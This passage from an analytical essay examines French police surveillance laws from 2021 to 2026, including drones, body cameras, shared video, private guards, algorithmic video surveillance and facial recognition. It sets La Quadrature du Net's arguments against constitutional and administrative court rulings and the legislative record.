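| A cap on numbers | Each authorisation states how many cameras may record at once |

The law's limit for gatherings is strict, but a prefect can renew a three-month permission for as long as the conditions hold. The prefect also decides each time how large an area and how many cameras are necessary. The law sets no special condition for using drones to prevent terrorism, and it keeps the 2021 exceptions to public notice.

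The law also added protections. The drones may not record sound or carry facial recognition software, and the police may not automatically link their images to other files. Recordings may normally be kept for at most seven days. If a drone happens to film the inside of a home, the operator must stop recording at once or, where that is impossible, delete the images within 48 hours. In criminal investigations, Parliament generally limited drone use to offences punishable by at least three years in prison. It also restored vehicle cameras in a narrower form, to record police interventions when an incident occurs or seems likely.

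The Conseil constitutionnel reviewed the law on 20 January 2022. It accepted drones for the state's forces but struck down the provisions for municipal police, the second time they had lost this power. It also attached two reservations. The first is a duty to rule out less intrusive means, which was the weakest part of Parliament's answer. The second bars police from using facial recognition on drone images sent to a computer on the ground. The law banned such software on the drone itself, which might have still allowed analysis on the ground, a use LQDN had predicted in October 2020.

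### Whether a drone can ever be necessary

In December 2021, before the Conseil ruled, LQDN argued publicly that police drones cannot pass a genuine test of necessity. Better safeguards would not answer this objection, because it concerns whether the police need drones at all.

LQDN's argument is based on the French data protection law of 1978, which now applies the EU directive. The police may process sensitive data, such as information revealing political opinions, religion or union membership, only in cases of "absolute necessity". A camera above a union march will often record such information. French police kept order at marches long before they had drones, and in December 2020 the minister failed to show that they could no longer do so without them. The argument is therefore strong for demonstrations, but harder to defend as a rule for every flight. When searching on foot for someone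 stranded on a cliff would be slow and dangerous, a drone may well be the only reasonable option.

The government issued the decree on 19 April 2023. It covers the police, gendarmes, customs officers and soldiers deployed inside France. Within two weeks, officers were flying drones over the May Day marches. Vie publique's official explainer, *Usage de drones par les forces de l'ordre* (2023), notes the criticism that followed.

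LQDN, the LDH and two other associations asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decree. One of them, the Association de défense des libertés constitutionnelles, also asked it to suspend the decree immediately, and LQDN intervened in support. The Conseil d'État (2023) refused the suspension on 24 May because it saw no serious doubt about the decree's legality at that stage.

The full judgment, on 30 December 2024, rejected all of LQDN's arguments. The judges said nobody could seriously argue that drones were never absolutely necessary for any of the law's purposes. They held that the check each prefect had to make for less intrusive means was enough to meet the directive's standard. They found the safeguards for sensitive data adequate because the police could not pick out a category of people by such data alone. LQDN had also argued that the decree let police use public-order flights for criminal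 investigations. The judges replied that reporting an offence filmed by chance did not change a flight's purpose.

Part of the challenge failed because Parliament had chosen the purposes. Opponents could not contest them by challenging the decree unless they argued that the law itself broke France's international commitments.

The judgment did make individual permissions easier to contest. A prefect may renew one only if a drone is still the only way to achieve the aim. Prefects must also, as far as possible, publish their decisions early enough for opponents to ask a judge to suspend them in urgent cases. Local courts must now settle whether drones are necessary one permission at a time. LQDN can bring such cases. In its intervention against the decree, La Quadrature du Net (2023) listed earlier rulings that had accepted its standing to challenge local drone decisions, including one by the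 Paris tribunal in June 2022. But this is slow work for an association, because someone has to notice each permission and sue before it expires, which for a march is when the march ends.

### Demonstrations and municipal police in 2026

The CNIL's *Les caméras aéroportées (notamment les drones)* (2025), a guide to the law on airborne cameras, listed the 2022 rules and the 2023 decree as the framework for the police and gendarmerie. In *Amendement N° CL455* (June 2026), Bernalicis, Abomangoli and colleagues, deputies of La France insoumise, proposed banning drones over political, union, activist and community gatherings. They wrote that observers and researchers had recorded the use of drones at demonstrations and in some working-class districts, and cited LQDN's warning that the police now used them systematically when a large gathering was likely.

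The amendment makes a political case and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the flights are. But if LQDN is right that police use drones systematically, it is hard to see how prefects are seriously looking for less intrusive means each time.

The Assembly's law committee voted to add the ban to the RIPOST bill, wide-ranging security legislation promoted by the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez. Parliament passed the bill in July, and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The committee's vote does not mean that the ban reached the final law. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the joint committee removed another amendment, on video analysis in supermarkets, and says the law considerably increases police surveillance powers overall.

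A separate government bill would let municipal police use drones in some cases, a power the Conseil constitutionnel struck down in 2021 and again in 2022. Lemarc (2026) reports in *Le projet de loi sur les polices municipales va-t-il être enterré ?* that the Senate passed the bill on 10 February 2026 and the Assembly's law committee passed it on 29 April. The government then moved the Assembly debate from June to a special session in September, but on 1 September the prime minister announced that the session would not take place.

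Mayors' associations, which want the bill, protested. Christophe Marion, one of the bill's rapporteurs in the Assembly, suspected that the government wanted to avoid a divisive security debate just before the budget, according to Jacquot (2026) in *Parlementaires et élus locaux craignent que le projet de loi sur les*. On 10 September the bill still had no date. The Assembly was due to stop sitting at the end of February 2027 for the presidential campaign, and deputies and senators would still have to agree on a common text before then.

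## Body cameras, shared video and private guards, and the argument about entrenchment

Drones needed a second law, but several other surveillance powers in the Sécurité globale law survived constitutional review in May 2021. Officers could send live video from their body cameras, municipal police could watch more street cameras, and private guards could watch for terrorists on the street. LQDN saw such powers as part of a process of entrenchment, in which a surveillance power becomes permanent and grows once police use it or Parliament legalises it.

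### Body cameras

French police could already film their interventions, but an officer could start recording only when an incident was happening or seemed likely. Article 45 let them transmit footage live to the command post and to colleagues on the same operation if there was a threat to people or property. It also let officers view their own recordings directly when this would help them find an offender, prevent imminent disorder, rescue someone or report the facts accurately.

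The deputies and senators who referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel objected that officers could film inside homes. They also thought the article was unfair to the person filmed, because only the officer could decide whether to switch the camera on and then watch the footage, including footage meant for later proceedings.

The Conseil constitutionnel rejected both complaints. It held that the conditions for recording kept officers from choosing purely at their own discretion when to film, and that courts could decide how much weight a recording deserved. Parliament had expressly required cameras to protect the recordings and log each viewing when officers consulted them during an intervention. The Conseil added a reservation that recordings must stay intact until they are deleted and that every viewing must be logged.

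The log could help a defence lawyer show that an officer watched the footage before writing a report. It does not stop the officer from fitting the report to the footage, and it is no help if the officer never started recording. In Amnesty International France's *Les limites des caméras-piétons utilisées par les forces de sécurité en France* (2026), the policing researcher Sebastian Roché explains that officers still start recording manually, case by case, when they think an incident is likely. The law limits their choice, but they judge whether its conditions apply.

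Body cameras can also expose police misconduct. At a protest against a reservoir at Sainte-Soline in March 2023, gendarmes' cameras recorded officers firing grenades directly at people, which is forbidden, and insulting protesters.

LQDN's main worry about Article 45 was facial recognition, which the law treated inconsistently. The article on drones, as quoted by Amnesty International France, banned automated facial recognition on drone images. WSWS (2021), a socialist news site, pointed out that the law had no such restriction for body cameras. The Conseil did not discuss this difference, and it was not among the complaints the Conseil summarised.

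### Shared video

Article 40 gave municipal police access to images from cameras that shopkeepers run on the street around their premises, and from cameras belonging to other public authorities. Opponents objected to the number of people who would see the images. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted the wider access but limited officers to cameras in their own town or group of towns. It reasoned that the law allowed access only for the needs of their mission, which ends at that boundary.

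Three other articles on sharing video survived without a reservation. Police could already receive live images from cameras in the shared areas of apartment buildings when they feared an imminent serious attack. Article 43 also lets them receive live images when people block the entrance or corridors. Article 44 lets security staff of the national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport operator, RATP, watch live transport video in state command rooms. Article 62 lets police receive video from trains and stations when any harm to people or property seems likely, whereas the earlier law required an imminent and serious threat. Operators may now also send recordings afterwards, not only live video.

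### Private guards, municipal police and detainees

Private guards normally work inside the sites they protect. Prefects could already, in exceptional cases, authorise them to patrol the street outside to prevent theft, damage or break-ins, and Article 29 added terrorist acts to these grounds. Opponents relied on Article 12 of the Declaration of 1789, under which protecting rights requires a public force. The Conseil interprets this article as forbidding the state to give general police powers to private persons.

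The Conseil found that Article 29 did not do this. The guards need the prefect's permission, may watch only for attacks on the property in their care and have no power to search people on these patrols. In a reservation, the Conseil added that they may not go beyond the "immediate surroundings" of that property. It gave no distance, so the limit will depend on what each prefect allows.

The Conseil was much stricter about Article 1, a five-year trial that would have given some municipal police investigative powers. Forces with at least fifteen officers could have applied to record eleven kinds of offence, including dangerous driving, drug use and serious damage to property. Officers could have taken down suspects' identities and, in drug and illegal street-selling cases, seized goods. The CNCDH (2020) had objected to giving municipal police such powers over matters as sensitive as drug use.

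Article 66 of the Constitution requires judicial authorities to direct and control criminal investigations. Article 1 of the law placed the heads of municipal police under the prosecutor's direction, but it did not provide for the prosecutor to give them instructions, as it is provided for the state's investigating officers. It also did not require them to report offences without delay or to have qualifications equivalent to those of state investigating officers. The Conseil concluded that the prosecutor's control was not direct and effective, and struck out the whole article. According to Lemarc, the stalled government bill on municipal police would bring back a version of these powers where the mayor wants them, again under the prosecutor.

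Article 41 allowed video monitoring of people in police custody and in isolation rooms at immigration detention centres. The head of security could order it for 48 hours and keep renewing it, and only had to inform the prosecutor. Custody can last six days, and isolation had no time limit. The Conseil struck down the article for breaching privacy. Parliament restored video monitoring in police custody, with tighter conditions, in the January 2022 law that brought back drones.

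### A victory or half of one

| Outcome in the Conseil's decision | Articles |
|---|---|
| Struck out, wholly or partly, for their content | 1, 41, 47, 48, 52 |
| Struck out, wholly or partly, as unrelated to the original bill | 2, 26, 57, 63, 68, 69 |
| One word struck out | 38 |
| Upheld with a reservation | 4, 29, 40, 45 |
| Upheld without one, as far as opponents had contested them | 21, 23, 34, 36, 43, 44, 46, 50, 53, 61, 62 |

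The Conseil struck out all or part of twelve articles, but opponents had not asked for all of these rulings. The Conseil objected on its own initiative to Article 38, where the word "notably" gave the government too much freedom to reorganise the regulator of private security. Also on its own initiative, it removed minor additions, such as rules for guards with dogs, because they had no link with the original bill. Deputies and senators had contested 21 articles, and 15 of those survived. The Conseil did not examine the law's other 53 articles, so people can still challenge them in later court cases.

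The #StopLoiSécuritéGlobale coordination's statement on the ruling circulated in two versions, one headed "victory" and the other "half-victory". "Half-victory" is the better description of the ruling as a whole. The coordination won on the articles about drones and images of police, which had brought most people into the campaign, but the article on body cameras, which it had also demanded be withdrawn, passed almost intact.

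Laurent Fabius, who presided over the Conseil constitutionnel, described the decision as a balance between public order and liberties that in no way reduced the state's ability to prevent disorder. This is largely right, because the ruling blocked only new powers and left the police with all those they already had.

### Trials, companies and the law

La Quadrature du Net called Technopolice the "engine" of the bill in the title of a post of 19 November 2020. It argued, roughly, that towns and companies first try out a surveillance technology, and Parliament then legalises it. As cameras and viewers multiply, the police want software to analyse the pictures, and Parliament later loosens the limits it set. LQDN now calls this a "strategy of small steps" that makes the technology part of daily life and prevents a real public debate about it.

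There is good evidence that local use often came before legislation. The Paris police flew drones and Marseille planned software to analyse its street video before any law allowed either. Picaud (2021), a study of digital security tools in French towns, found that their use was growing fast and with relatively little transparency. The Observatoire des multinationales describes how, during the first lockdown, the company Two-I launched Vigilance, an image analysis program it had designed for running cities and rebranded for the pandemic. Félix Tréguer, a researcher and LQDN member, treats the technology as both a market and a threat to liberties in his book *Technopolice*, according to a review in Books & Ideas (2026).

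It is harder to show that companies shaped the 2021 law. The lobbying register contains 130 declarations about the law, of which 108 mention contact with Parliament and 85 with ministers, their advisers or the president's staff. The HATVP reports that, besides AI trials, the video surveillance trade body wanted legal rules for metadata, automatic number-plate reading and sound analysis. Première Ligue, a professional sports body, wanted a trial of biometrics in stadiums. SNCF asked for rules that made it easier for its plain-clothes security staff to use body cameras.

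But much of the lobbying was about other things. An association of corporate security directors filed 33 declarations, more than almost anyone else, and some of its requests would have tightened regulation, including limits on subcontracting and the publication of every penalty against security companies. Philip Morris France wanted municipal police to have more powers against illegal tobacco sales. The declarations show what organisations requested, not whether they changed the text. The 2021 law contained neither the AI trials nor the stadium biometrics. Parliament authorised a trial of AI video analysis two years later, which fits LQDN's account but does not prove that the lobbying caused it.

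Widespread use does not always lead to legalisation, either. Some supermarkets use software that analyses customers' movements to detect theft. La Quadrature du Net reports that the Conseil d'État and the CNIL found such software illegal, but that shops still use it widely. As LQDN would expect, a politician tried to legalise the existing practice. Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, proposed an amendment to the 2026 RIPOST law, but the joint committee removed it, and he has so far failed.

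### Whether a legal framework helps

Supporters of legislation replied that police and companies would use these technologies anyway, so a law would at least add safeguards. The Conseil constitutionnel's ruling on drones followed similar reasoning, and the 2022 law set limits that had not existed during the lockdown flights.

This reply holds only if the practice cannot be stopped, which was doubtful for police drones. Parliament could have left in place the December 2020 court ban on filming gatherings in Paris, so its choice was not limited to regulated or unregulated flights.

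The reply is more realistic for software in shops, because rulings against it have not ended its use. But if the authorities do not enforce existing rules, new safeguards may not work much better. A legal framework is most useful when someone outside the police can check whether officers obey it, as courts can with a prefect's published permission for a drone. It is less useful when an officer looks someone up on a phone, because that person may never hear about the search.

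### Demand for analysis and looser limits

LQDN's claim that more cameras create demand for automated analysis is plausible, because no police force has enough people to watch all its screens. But the 2021 law was only one source of new images. LQDN itself now says that protesters post thousands of videos that the police can use, so demand for analysis would have grown even if Parliament had rejected Articles 40 and 45. Letting the police film more also does not always let them analyse more of what they film, since the 2022 rules bar facial recognition on drone images.

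The claim that legal limits loosen over time has better support, some of it in the 2021 law. Article 62 removed the requirement of an imminent and serious threat before transport operators could share video. Article 4 let municipal police check bags and pat people down, with their consent, at any sporting or cultural event. Previously, the event had to have more than 300 spectators. Article 34 removed the special approval that private guards had needed for pat-downs. Each change was fairly small and kept some safeguards, and the Conseil upheld all three, adding a reservation against discrimination to Article 4.

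Later developments are similar. Roché says in the interview with Amnesty International France that transport security staff and ticket inspectors have been allowed to wear body cameras since 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net, the RIPOST law lets the authorities keep number-plate reader data for a year and search a vehicle's past movements even outside a criminal investigation. Intelligence services may also analyse these movements with algorithms.

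Courts and Parliament have sometimes removed or narrowed a power. The Conseil has twice blocked municipal police from using drones, and the 2022 drone law was narrower than the 2021 text. But the general direction has been towards more powers. An interviewer in Ballast's *En France, la surveillance de la population est extrêmement développée* (2022) told LQDN that no year passed without a law extending surveillance or police powers.

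Algorithmic video surveillance, in which software searches camera images for events or behaviour classed as suspicious, is LQDN's best example. Parliament authorised a trial in its 2023 law for the Paris Olympics, excluding facial recognition, then extended it to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Games. Article 50 of the RIPOST law, in force since the summer of 2026, extends it again, to 2030. According to LQDN, the software was at first limited to particular events, such as concerts and football matches, but the authorities may now also use it around public buildings and places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. They may authorise it for three months at a time and renew the permission as long as the threat lasts. A trial should give Parliament a reason to stop if the results are poor, but Parliament extended this one to more years and more places even though the official committee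 that evaluated it had doubted its effectiveness.

### Facial recognition and the protests of autumn 2026

In October 2026, school students blockaded their schools and joined a movement against the cost of living. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) argues that image analysis was probably the tool the police used most against them. It lists street and shop cameras, drones and the protesters' own videos as sources of images. Officers can compare a face with photographs in the criminal records file, which also includes people prosecutors never charged. LQDN calls the legal basis for this very doubtful and cites a finding by the investigative outlet Disclose that police used the system up to a million times in 2024.

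Gérald Darmanin, by then justice minister, announced that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify participants in the movement. LQDN responded on 2 November with *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), an extract from a brochure it had published in March. In it, LQDN demands a complete ban and rejects any improvement of the legal framework. The extract places facial recognition in a history that includes Alphonse Bertillon's system of body measurements from 1883, the identity booklets that the state imposed on "nomads" from 1912 and the Vichy government's identity card. LQDN argues that software that can read any face in public amounts to a permanent identity check.

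LQDN objects to the loss of anonymity itself, so better accuracy or stricter logging would not answer its objection. The argument is strong against identifying everyone in a crowd, but weaker against comparing one picture of a violent attack with a police file, which officers could do by eye, though much more slowly.

Police also use facial recognition away from protests. In La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), the Disclose journalist Ariane Lavrilleux discusses her finding that all police officers and gendarmes have such a tool on their work phones and use it illegally. Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook, told Disclose that officers in Marseille photographed him during a check in April 2025 and learned his immigration status without asking for his papers.

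In October 2020 LQDN predicted that the police would use facial recognition on demonstrators, and Darmanin's announcement bears this out. But LQDN expected live body-camera footage to be central, and body cameras are not among the sources it listed in 2026. The power to search the criminal records file by face dates from 2012, so the police would have had it even if the Conseil constitutionnel had struck down the whole Sécurité globale law.
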